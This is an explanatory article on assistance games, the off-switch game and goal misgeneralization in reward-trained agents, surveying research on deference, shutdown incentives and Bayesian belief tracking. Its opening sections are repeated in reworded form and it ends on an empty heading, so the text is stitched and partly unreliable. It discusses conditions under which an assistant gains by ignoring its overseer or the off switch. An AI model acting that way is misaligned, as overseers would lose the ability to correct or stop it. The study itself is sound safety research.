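# Goal misgeneralization in agents trained on assistance-game rewards

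## What is an assistance game, and what is goal misgeneralization?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant working on the same task. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the assistant has to infer the goal from what the person says and does. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included Stuart Russell developed the model to address an old worry that people are bad at writing down exactly what they want, and that a machine that treats an incomplete instruction as final may do damage in carrying it out. An assistant that plays the game well takes into account that its estimate of the goal might be wrong. When a mistake would do more harm than a delay, it asks, waits for approval or lets the person switch it off.

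Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system earns a correctly designed reward throughout training, then skilfully pursues something else in circumstances it has not met before. The best-known case is a video-game agent that seemed to have learned to fetch a coin but had actually learned to run to the right.

Goal misgeneralization can become a concern in assistance games when the player being trained is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers). A network that scores well may be keeping track of what the person might want, or it may have learned habits that happened to earn a high score, such as asking a question whenever the person sounds confused.

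### The definition

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the game its standard definition, and many papers still use their name for it, CIRL for short. They were reacting to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that watch someone behave and infer the reward that would explain the behaviour. Simply adopting the inferred reward goes wrong in an obvious way: a robot that watches someone make for the coffee machine every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, and should not start wanting coffee itself. Silent watching is also a slow way to learn, since a person can explain and demonstrate, and a robot can ask. So they gave the robot one fixed aim, to maximize the person's reward whatever that turns out to be, and made the person a second player. The game has these parts:

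- S is the set of states the world can be in, and s is one such state.
- A^H and A^R are the sets of actions open to the human and to the assistant (the R is for "robot").
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the human does a^H and the assistant does a^R in state s.
- θ, a member of a set Θ, stands for the reward parameters, the hidden quantity that fixes what the human wants in a given episode. The human sees it and the assistant does not.
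- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward, and both players get the same one. An action that earns a point under one θ may lose a point under another.
- P_0(s, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and goal, which both players know in advance.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The smaller it is, the less later reward counts.

For example, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) sets up an assistance game in the block-building game Minecraft. Here, s is the current arrangement of blocks and players, and θ is the finished house the human has in mind. Placing or breaking a block correctly gives a reward of +1, and doing so incorrectly gives −1. The paper suggests that for a programming assistant, θ could be the set of tests that the finished code should pass.

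A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In their version the human's policy π_H looks at the state and at θ, while the assistant's policy π_R looks at the history of states and actions so far. The quantity to maximize is the expected return:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ]

t is the time step, Σ adds up the rewards, and E averages over everything random in the game, including the draw of θ. Because J covers all the goals a person might turn out to have, an assistant that is excellent at one goal and useless at the rest scores badly. J does not directly reward the human for teaching or the assistant for asking. Both are worth doing only because they lead to more of the shared reward later.

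### Why belief sums up the past

If the human follows a fixed, known policy whose only hidden input is θ, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent decision problem in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. Because θ stays constant for the whole episode, the history is useful beyond the present state only as evidence of how likely each θ is. A probability distribution over the possible goals, updated as the human acts, is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains everything the assistant needs from the past. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the stronger result that, even when the human's policy is also open to choice, some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the assistant's belief about θ.

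The updating follows Bayes' rule. Multiply the old belief in each goal by the probability that a human with that goal would have done what the human just did, then rescale so that the beliefs add up to 1:

new belief in θ = π_H(a^H | s, θ) × old belief in θ ÷ (the same product summed over all goals)

Suppose a builder wants either a wall or a tower, and the assistant assigns each goal a probability of 0.5. The builder then places a block beside the last one. A builder who wants a wall does this with probability 0.8, and one who wants a tower does it with probability 0.3. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the wall and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the tower. These sum to 0.55, so the assistant's probability that the builder wants a wall rises to 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73. A second block placed the same way, with the same probabilities, would raise it to about 0.88.

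The 0.8 and the 0.3 come from the human model, the assistant's assumed rule of human behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how this model affects what the assistant infers. In its block-building example, placing a block to the side is the only good move for one target shape and one of two equally good moves for the other. An assistant that assumes the human builds as if alone, and almost never errs, gives that move a probability of 1 under the first shape and 1/2 under the second. Suppose the human wants the first shape and the assistant's initial belief in it is 1/4. Seeing the move raises that belief only to 0.4, so the assistant still bets on the second shape, and no move available to the human would have prevented this. An assistant that assumes the human picked the block partly to send a message identifies the right shape from that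 one move. Both assistants apply Bayes' rule correctly, so the difference comes from their human models.

Two assistants with the same average estimate of what the human wants can still differ in how much they gain from asking. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If this is the robot's last move, only its average estimate of θ matters. It should make paperclips if the estimate is above 5/9, staples if it is below 4/9, and the mixture in between. A robot that is sure the human values both equally therefore makes the mixture, and so does one that thinks it equally likely that the human wants only paperclips or only staples. If the robots can ask first, the answer is worth nothing to the one that is already sure. It is worth 40 units to the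 uncertain one, which can then make 90 of the item the human wants instead of 50.

### The off-switch game

People worried about AI safety became interested in assistance games because of a result about a very simple case. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the plan and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

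Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by letting the human use the off switch instead of acting at once.

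The general theorem is that if a human always allows actions of positive value and blocks all others, deferring to the human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds for the same reason that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. When the booking's value could lie anywhere from −40 to 60, booking at once has an expected value of 10, and proposing it first has an expected value of 18. When the range is −10 to 90, so that the assistant is 90 percent sure the human will be pleased, the figures are 40 and 40.5. Proposing first is still better, but it would be worse if asking reduced the value by one unit. A good assistant should therefore ask fewer questions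 when it has less doubt or when its questions are a bother.

The theorem assumes that the human knows the value of the action and chooses accordingly. If she presses the wrong button with probability e in the example above, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which drops below the 2 units from acting at once when e passes 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not have a big red off switch within the toddler's reach. The robot's uncertainty matters just as much, because a robot that is certain of the action's value has nothing to learn from a human who sometimes errs and does better to ignore her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different model of human error, in which the assistant learns the human's preferences from noisy choices.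 It shows that an assistant with no uncertainty about what the human wants has no incentive to leave the switch alone.

She also has to know everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has a piece of code for deleting files and can see whether it suits an old or a new operating system, but only the human knows which system she runs. Old-style code is fairly safe on either system, while new-style code crashes the computer if the system is old. If the assistant always waits for approval, the pair's average payoff is 1. If it runs old-style code without asking and waits only when the code is new-style, the average is 1.75, the highest they can achieve. The paper also notes that the original result requires both players to have the same payoff and human feedback not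 to reduce it. Neth adds conditions on the robot: it must maximize expected utility, be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and read the human's answer without error.

I would draw a practical moral from these exceptions, if the term "deference" covers asking, waiting and accepting correction or shutdown alike.

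## What is an assistance game, and what is goal misgeneralization?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant working on the same task. They share one reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the assistant has to infer the goal from what the person says and does. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included Stuart Russell developed the model to address an old worry that people are bad at writing down exactly what they want, and that a machine that treats an incomplete instruction as final may do damage carrying it out. An assistant that plays the game well recognizes that its estimate of the goal may be wrong, so it asks, waits for approval or lets the person switch it off when a mistake would be worse than a delay.

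Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system earns a correctly designed reward throughout training but then skilfully pursues a different goal in new situations. The best-known case is a video-game agent that seemed to have learned to fetch a coin but had actually learned to run to the right.

Training a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers) to play an assistance game can lead to goal misgeneralization. A network with a high score may be keeping track of what the person might want, or it may have learned habits that happened to raise its score during training, such as asking a question whenever the person sounds confused.

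### The definition

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the game its standard definition, and many papers still use their name for it, CIRL for short. They were reacting to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer, from watching someone behave, the reward that would explain the behaviour. Simply adopting the inferred reward goes wrong in an obvious way: a robot that watches someone make for the coffee machine every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, and should not start wanting coffee itself. Silent watching also wastes opportunities, since a person can explain and demonstrate, and a robot can ask. So they gave the robot one fixed aim, to maximize the person's reward whatever that turns out to be, and made the person a second player. The game has these parts:

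- S is the set of states the world can be in, and s is one such state.
- A^H and A^R are the sets of actions open to the human and to the assistant (the superscript R is for "robot").
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the human does a^H and the assistant does a^R in state s.
- θ, a member of a set Θ, stands for the reward parameters, the hidden quantity that fixes what the human wants in a given episode. The human sees it and the assistant does not.
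- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward, and both players get the same one. An action that earns a point under one θ may lose a point under another.
- P_0(s, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and goal, which both players know in advance.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The smaller it is, the less later reward counts.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) sets up a game of this kind in the block-building game Minecraft. The state s is the current arrangement of blocks and players, and θ is the finished house the human has in mind. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns +1, and doing so incorrectly earns −1. The paper suggests that for a programming assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass.

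A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In their version the human's policy π_H depends on the state and on θ, while the assistant's policy π_R depends on the history of states and actions so far. The quantity to maximize is the expected return:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ]

Here t is the time step, Σ sums the rewards over time, and E averages over everything random in the game, including the draw of θ. An assistant that does very well on one goal but fails on the rest scores badly because J averages over goals. J includes no separate reward for the human teaching or the assistant asking questions. Both are worth doing only because they lead to more shared reward later.

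### Why belief sums up the past

Suppose the human follows a fixed, known policy with one hidden input, θ. The assistant then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker sees only part of the world's state. Because θ stays constant throughout the episode, the only useful information the history adds to the present state is how likely each θ is. A probability distribution over the possible goals, updated as the human acts, is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains everything the assistant needs from the past. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a related result: when the human's policy is also open to choice, some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the present state and the assistant's belief.

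The updating follows Bayes' rule. Multiply the old belief in each goal by the probability that a human with that goal would have done what the human just did, then rescale so that the beliefs add up to 1:

new belief in θ = π_H(a^H | s, θ) × old belief in θ ÷ (the same product summed over all goals)

Suppose a builder wants either a wall or a tower, and the assistant assigns each a probability of 0.5. The builder then places a block beside the last one. Someone who wants a wall does this with probability 0.8, and someone who wants a tower does it with probability 0.3. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.40 for the wall and 0.15 for the tower, so the assistant's probability that the builder wants a wall rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73. If the builder places a second block the same way and the same probabilities apply, it rises to about 0.88.

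The 0.8 and the 0.3 come from the human model, the assumed rule of human behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much the assistant's conclusions depend on this model. In its block-building example, placing a block to the side is the only good move for one target shape and one of two equally good moves for the other. An assistant that assumes the human builds as if alone, and almost never errs, gives that move a probability of 1 under the first shape and 1/2 under the second. If it began with a belief of 1/4 in the first shape, the move raises that belief only to 0.4. The assistant still bets on the wrong shape, and no available move by the human would have prevented this. An assistant that assumes the human picked the block partly to send a message identifies the shape in one step. Both assistants apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they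 assume different human models.

An assistant's uncertainty about what the human wants affects whether it should ask before acting. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. If this is the robot's last move, its best choice depends only on its average estimate of θ. It should make paperclips if that average is above 5/9, staples if it is below 4/9, and the mixture in between. A robot that is sure the human likes both equally will therefore make the mixture, and so will a robot that thinks the human is equally likely to want only paperclips or only staples. If the robots can ask first, the answer is worth nothing to the one that is already sure, but it is worth 40 units to the other, which can then make 90 of the right item instead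 of 50 of each.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contains the result that made assistance games interesting to people worried about AI safety. In its small game, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the plan and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

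Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The off switch is therefore worth 6 − 2 = 4 to the robot.

The general theorem is that if the human always allows actions that benefit her and blocks those that harm her, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning matches the old result that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. When the booking's value could lie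 anywhere from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and proposing it first is worth 18. When the range is −10 to 90, so that the assistant is 90 percent sure the human will be pleased, the figures are 40 and 40.5. Booking at once would then be better if asking reduced the value by even one unit. A good assistant should therefore ask fewer questions as its doubt shrinks, and cut back sooner when they bother the human.

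The theorem depends on the human knowing the value of the action and choosing accordingly. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e in the ±10 example, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which falls below the 2 units from acting at once when e passes 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not show the toddler an off switch. The theorem depends just as much on the robot's uncertainty, because a robot that is certain of the action's value has nothing to learn from a human who sometimes errs, and does better to ignore her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also finds, in a model where the assistant learns the human's tastes from noisy choices, that the incentive to leave the switch alone disappears without uncertainty about what the human wants.

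The human must also know everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one of their examples, an assistant has code for deleting files and can see whether it suits an old or a new operating system, but only the human knows which system she runs. Old-style code does little harm on the wrong system, but new-style code crashes it. If the assistant always waits for approval, the pair's average payoff is at most 1. If it runs old-style code without asking and waits only when the code is new-style, they average 1.75, the highest possible. Garber and colleagues also note that the original result assumes that asking for feedback doesn't lower the payoff and that both players receive the same payoff. Neth adds that the robot must maximize expected utility, be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes'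 rule, and read the human's answer without error.

Because there are so many exceptions, how often an assistant defers (asks, waits, or accepts correction or shutdown) is a poor measure of how well it plays the game. An ideal assistant sometimes acts without deferring, and how often it defers depends on how uncertain it is about θ and how much reward a mistake or a question would lose.

### How a network learns to play

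These theorems describe the best policy, but a neural network need not contain anything like it. Neth remarks that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility.

A network learns its policy through training. In the simplest method that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, each episode starts with a goal house drawn at random from a training collection, and the network plays alongside a simulated human who can see the goal. The training program, which also has access to the goal, adds up the reward. It then estimates how a slight change to each of the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, would alter that reward, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that should increase it. This is gradient descent (strictly, ascent, since the aim is to raise the reward). Over very many episodes,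 these adjustments favour behaviour that earns more reward. Some methods also train the network to predict things such as the human's next action, but the simplest method uses only the reward, and no step writes a belief about θ into the network or checks for one.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. An assistant can hardly avoid one, because it is trained on certain goals with one simulation of human behavior, then used by real people who behave differently and bring other goals.

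### Right reward, wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved it to random places. The agent ran and jumped as competently as before, generally ignored the coin, and carried on to the end of the level. (More varied training levels make this rarer.)

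They call the coin the intended objective, and they call whatever the agent now appears to pursue its behavioural objective. A behavioural objective describes what the agent does, and more than one description may fit. They made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

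A wrong reward produces a different failure. In a textbook example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite, a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The CoinRun agent instead scores low on a good reward, because it runs past the coin even though the game still gives 10 points for it.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from plain incompetence. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and in training an expert partner visited them in the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as well as before but followed its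 partner, even as it incurred penalties it could observe. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization, because their definition requires that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting and that its behaviour fit some other goal. The definition does not require the system to contain any representation of a goal.

Langosco and colleagues formalize the point about competence by asking whether an agent pursuing some reward would be more likely to produce a given stretch of behaviour than a mechanism pursuing none. Their definition also requires low reward in the new setting, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they don't formally specify how low. The missing threshold hardly matters for the CoinRun agent, but it might matter for an assistant that asks a few too many questions.

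Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained network pursues the objective it was trained on. Much of the early discussion concerned networks that internally search for ways to reach a goal, but goal misgeneralization can happen without such a search.

An assistance game with a simulated human makes the question more precise, because the training program has access to θ and the reward is therefore correct by construction. The intended goal is to serve θ, whatever its value. A misgeneralizing assistant would competently pursue a different goal that coincided with serving θ in training. Shah and colleagues found behavior that hints at what this might look like. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the two unknowns in an expression before evaluating it. When a new expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher's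 output requested the missing values. For 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the output was "What's 6?" That question plainly owed more to the format of the dialogue than to any missing information. However, Gopher picked up the pattern from examples in its prompt, without any reward, so the case is only related to misgeneralization from assistance-game rewards.

Reward can fail to weed out such a habit if training includes too few situations where the habit lowers reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a situation "distinguishing" if a policy that is ideal for the substitute goal can do badly there on the true goal. They proved that, with total reward on a scale from 0 to 1, if distinguishing situations make up at most a fraction ε of training, some policy comes within ε of the best training reward and still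 pursues the substitute goal in deployment. They did not show how likely training is to find such a policy.

The payoffs from the off-switch example can be used to illustrate how this could happen to an assistant. Suppose each question reduces the payoff by 1, and the human's behaviour so far leaves the odds at 60 to 40 in half the episodes and 95 to 5 in the other half. Asking is worth 5 and acting at once is worth 2 when the odds are 60 to 40, while asking is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9 when they are 95 to 5. A policy that tracks its belief asks in the doubtful episodes, acts in the others, and averages 7. If the simulated human says "hmm" in exactly the doubtful episodes, a policy that asks whenever it hears "hmm" also averages 7. But with a customer who doesn't say "hmm" even when the goal is unclear, the first policy still scores 5 in the doubtful episodes, while the second scores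 2.

The belief-tracker's deference is uncertainty-driven, meaning that it depends on what the assistant has reason to believe about θ and on the downsides of making a mistake or asking a question. The other policy's deference is cue-driven; a surface feature that accompanied uncertainty in training triggers it. An assistance-game reward scores behaviour. In the one-round form that *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) uses, the assistant's policy is a mapping from the human's action to its own, so two policies with the same mapping earn the same reward even if their internal computations differ. A network that asked at the right moments throughout training could therefore be either kind. Which kind does gradient descent tend to produce, and how could anyone tell them apart?

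## Does earning the most reward require keeping track of uncertainty?

To earn the most reward, an agent must act as if it kept track of uncertainty, at least in the situations that training contains. In an assistance game, the goal θ changes from episode to episode and the network never observes it, so a network that ignores the evidence about θ treats everyone alike and loses reward. A network with the highest possible score would choose as well as an agent that updates a belief by Bayes' rule. It is harder to establish whether the network would also need something like an internal belief, and the best evidence comes from games much simpler than assistance games.

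### Why training favours Bayesian behaviour

The argument comes from research on meta-learning, which trains a network on a whole family of tasks so that it can adapt to a new one without any further change to its weights. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the theory. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a hidden parameter. The network, which has a memory, then acts or makes predictions, and the program adjusts the weights to improve the average score over a great many episodes. That average is an estimate, from samples, of the very quantity that a Bayes-optimal agent maximizes. (A Bayes-optimal agent has the highest expected score open to anyone who knows how often each hidden parameter comes up, but not which one has come up this time.)

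Suppose each episode uses a new coin, whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The network sees a few tosses and outputs a probability that the next one will be heads. Coins that favour heads are over-represented among the training episodes that open with heads, tails, heads, and in the long run 60 percent of these episodes continue with another head. The network therefore scores best if it outputs 0.6 after this opening, which is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives. Training pushes the output towards this value because of how often heads comes next in these episodes, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into the network.

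The same reasoning covers actions. For an agent that makes one decision after seeing some evidence h, the average reward is

J(π) = Σ_h P(h) · Σ_θ P(θ | h) · R(h, π(h); θ)

Here P(h) is the probability that training produces the evidence h, P(θ | h) is the probability that Bayes' rule would assign to θ after h, and π(h) is the action the policy takes. The action taken after one h doesn't affect the terms for any other, so after each h the best policy takes the action with the highest average reward under P(θ | h). In longer episodes, an action can also produce evidence that improves later choices, but the optimal policy still bases its choices on P(θ | h).

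Ortega and colleagues also claimed that the network's memory should come to hold a sufficient statistic, meaning all the relevant information from the past, though possibly with superfluous detail. Their theory assumes that training reaches the best available score and that the network is capable of the optimal solution. In memory states that training never produced, the outcome depends on how the network happens to generalize. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) lists the ways in which real models can miss the Bayesian solution: too little expressive power, too little data, imperfect optimization and inputs unlike those in training.

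### Comparing a network's memory with a belief

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on fourteen tasks simple enough for the Bayes-optimal solution to be calculated. In ten of them, the network received a series of observations, such as coin tosses or draws from a bell curve with an unknown centre, and gave probabilities for the next one. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent pulls one of two levers at each step and receives a reward. Trying the less familiar lever may lower the immediate reward but reveal a better option. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had new hidden parameters. The networks were recurrent, meaning they carry a set of numbers, called their state, from each step to the next.

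The researchers trained ten networks per task and compared them with the Bayes-optimal agent over 500 episodes. The networks' predictions were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal agent's, and so were their rewards on the bandit tasks. The networks differed from one another early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. In plotted examples, they continued to behave this way for 30 steps, 50% longer than any training episode. Networks that could see only a short window of recent steps did far worse. Widening the window to the whole episode almost closed the gap on some tasks, but on others performance levelled off before the gap closed.

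A network that behaves like the Bayes-optimal agent may not keep the same information in its internal state. On a two-lever bandit where each pull either gives a reward or doesn't, the Bayes-optimal agent needs only four numbers, the successes and failures of each lever. To find out whether the networks did something equivalent, Mikulik and colleagues adapted a test called simulation from theoretical computer science. It treats each agent as a machine that takes an input, moves to a new state and gives an output. Machine M simulates machine N if every state of N can be translated into a state of M so that, on the same inputs, the two machines keep moving through matching states and giving the same outputs. Two machines that simulate each other perform equivalent computations.

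With neural networks the match can only be approximate, so the test runs as follows:

1. Feed both agents the same inputs and record their states.
2. Train a small separate network to translate one agent's states into the other's.
3. Measure the *state dissimilarity*, the average squared error of the translation on new episodes.
4. Put the translated states into the receiving agent and measure the *output dissimilarity*, the difference between its outputs and those of the original agent.
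5. Repeat in the opposite direction.

Translating the networks' states into Bayesian ones worked well by both measures, but the reverse translation worked less well and sometimes produced clearly wrong outputs. This is probably because the networks store more information than they need. The Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter. A network may represent the two sequences differently, because training doesn't penalize storing the order, and then one Bayesian state has several possible translations.

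On the bandits, training often did not improve the state dissimilarity. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a recurrent network with random weights maps almost every history to a different state, so a flexible translator can recover the counts from that state. A good translation into Bayesian states may therefore show only that the network has preserved the history, which an untrained network also does.

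In the translation from network states to Bayesian states, if the Bayesian state is recovered, the output measure just repeats the comparison of behaviour, because the receiving agent produces the ordinary Bayes-optimal output. A network that stored the raw history and applied an unrelated but equally effective rule would pass. Translating from Bayesian states to network states, where the trained networks fell short, is a more demanding test because a network can pass only if it has discarded the same information that a Bayesian belief discards.

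### When the agent has to buy information

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the simulation test on six classes of task in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, comparing two ways of training. In the conventional agent, reward shapes both the memory and the policy. In the other, the memory learns only by predicting the next observation and reward, while a separate policy network takes a compressed summary of the memory as input and learns from reward. Both agents have a narrow "bottleneck" layer between memory and action.

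Two of the tasks resemble the choice between asking and acting. In Tiger, one of two doors hides a treasure with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger with a reward of -100. Listening has a reward of -1 and gives an unreliable report of where the tiger is. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is over 91 percent sure that the treasure is behind it. If the tiger stays put and the reports are 80 percent accurate, the agent needs at least two more reports favoring one door than the other to be that sure. At 70 percent accuracy, it needs at least three more.

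The "oracle bandit" has ten ordinary levers, one of which pays 5 while the others pay 1. An eleventh lever pays a tenth of the winning lever's number, so a payout of 0.3 means that lever 3 is the winner. Its average payout is 0.55, lower than that of any other lever. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, an agent with six pulls collects about 25.6 on average if it pulls the eleventh lever first and then the winner five times, and 14.4 if it tries ordinary levers in turn until it finds the winner.

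The table gives one setting from each class. The figures are state dissimilarities, in hundredths, for the translation from Bayesian beliefs to the bottleneck layer. A lower figure means the layer is closer to a Bayesian belief. The scale varies with the task, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | What is hidden | Did reward-only training approach the best return? | Reward only | With prediction |
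|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | How often each lever pays | Yes | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Dynamic bandit, symmetric levers | Whether each lever is currently good or bad | Yes | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Tiger, 70% accurate reports | Which door hides the tiger | Yes | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 70% accurate reports | Where the tiger is now | No | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Oracle bandit | Which lever pays 5 | No | 51.3 | 2.3 |
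| Cart with a hidden goal | Which end of the track is the goal | Yes | 30.5 | 13.2 |

In four of these rows, the reward-only agent came close to the best possible return even though its bottleneck matched the belief less well than its rival's. It failed on the oracle bandit, where it learned to pull the informative lever first but did not consistently use what the payout revealed. An assistant with the same fault could still build the wrong house after asking the user a good question.

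The table does not show a limit on the gain from prediction. In the recurrent layer, which holds the memory, neither kind of agent formed anything close to a belief. On the two-armed bandit, the predictive agent was further from one (21.4) than the conventional agent (11.4). The belief-like summary appeared only in the bottleneck, and it depended on a training penalty for changing the summary more than the new evidence warrants. On the oracle bandit, removing that penalty raised one measure of output dissimilarity from about 3 to 59. Training the memory on reward as well as prediction brought no further improvement.

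In easier conditions, reward alone can teach an agent to explore. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents trained only to maximize reward explored a three-armed bandit well enough to beat Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a guess from the current belief and acts as though the guess were true. The agents needed enough memory, and tasks that recurred often enough for early discoveries to be useful later. They still explored when the experimenters stopped giving them any credit for reward in later episodes, so information-gathering can evidently appear without training that credits its later benefits. This weakens the case for reading an assistant's questions as a sign that it is weighing the value of the answers.

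### High scores without the hidden state

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured separately whether a network earns a high score and whether it tracks what it supposedly needs to track. The agent steers a small machine with a few hidden states. It chooses about half of the symbols that drive the machine, the rest are random, and the reward is 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state. In the simplest case, the hidden state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent sees every symbol and could in principle work out the state exactly, so the task tests memory, not belief under uncertainty.

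Allchin used a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations, to check whether agents represented the state. Agents trained on reward failed to represent it adequately on 106 of 153 newly generated machines, even though the same kind of network could do so when trained to directly. They failed most often (on 86 of 103 machines) when no symbol ever merged two states, so that the agent could never safely forget anything. On the 106 machines where agents failed, their median reward was 48 percent of the best achievable, and it reached 85 percent on only 2. The theory therefore holds up fairly well for this population of tasks, because agents that lost track of the state usually earned much less than the best achievable reward.

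Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, found that transformers can make good decisions without treating evidence as a Bayesian would. They trained transformers to predict good choices in bandit problems, with no reward signal to maximize. Then they altered the record of past pulls in ways that should make no difference, either sorting the pulls by payout or replacing each lever's payouts with random numbers around the same average. In the simpler bandits, a Bayesian needs only the number of pulls and the total payout for each lever, and neither alteration changes those. Yet the transformers' choices shifted systematically, even in a variant whose performance closely matched that of Thompson sampling. Sorting could not affect an architecture that was unable to register order, but that architecture's choices still shifted when the payouts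 changed.

Each of these tests used 5,000 bandits, enough to detect even a small shift, so the failures show that the departures from Bayes are systematic, but not that they are large. On a pure prediction problem, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) found that a transformer's distance from the Bayesian answer generally shrank with more training data and longer contexts. In a heavily trained model, the distance nearly disappeared after three or four examples.

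Chen and colleagues' second test would not suit an assistant. They let the model generate its own future evidence and checked whether the average probability of each choice stayed constant, as it must for an agent that samples from its belief. An assistant that asks when unsure should fail that test, because it can expect to ask less once it has answers. Altering the record, as they also did, would work better. If two conversations support the same belief about θ and leave the same choices open, an assistant with uncertainty-driven deference should behave the same way after both.

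### Beliefs that call for the same action

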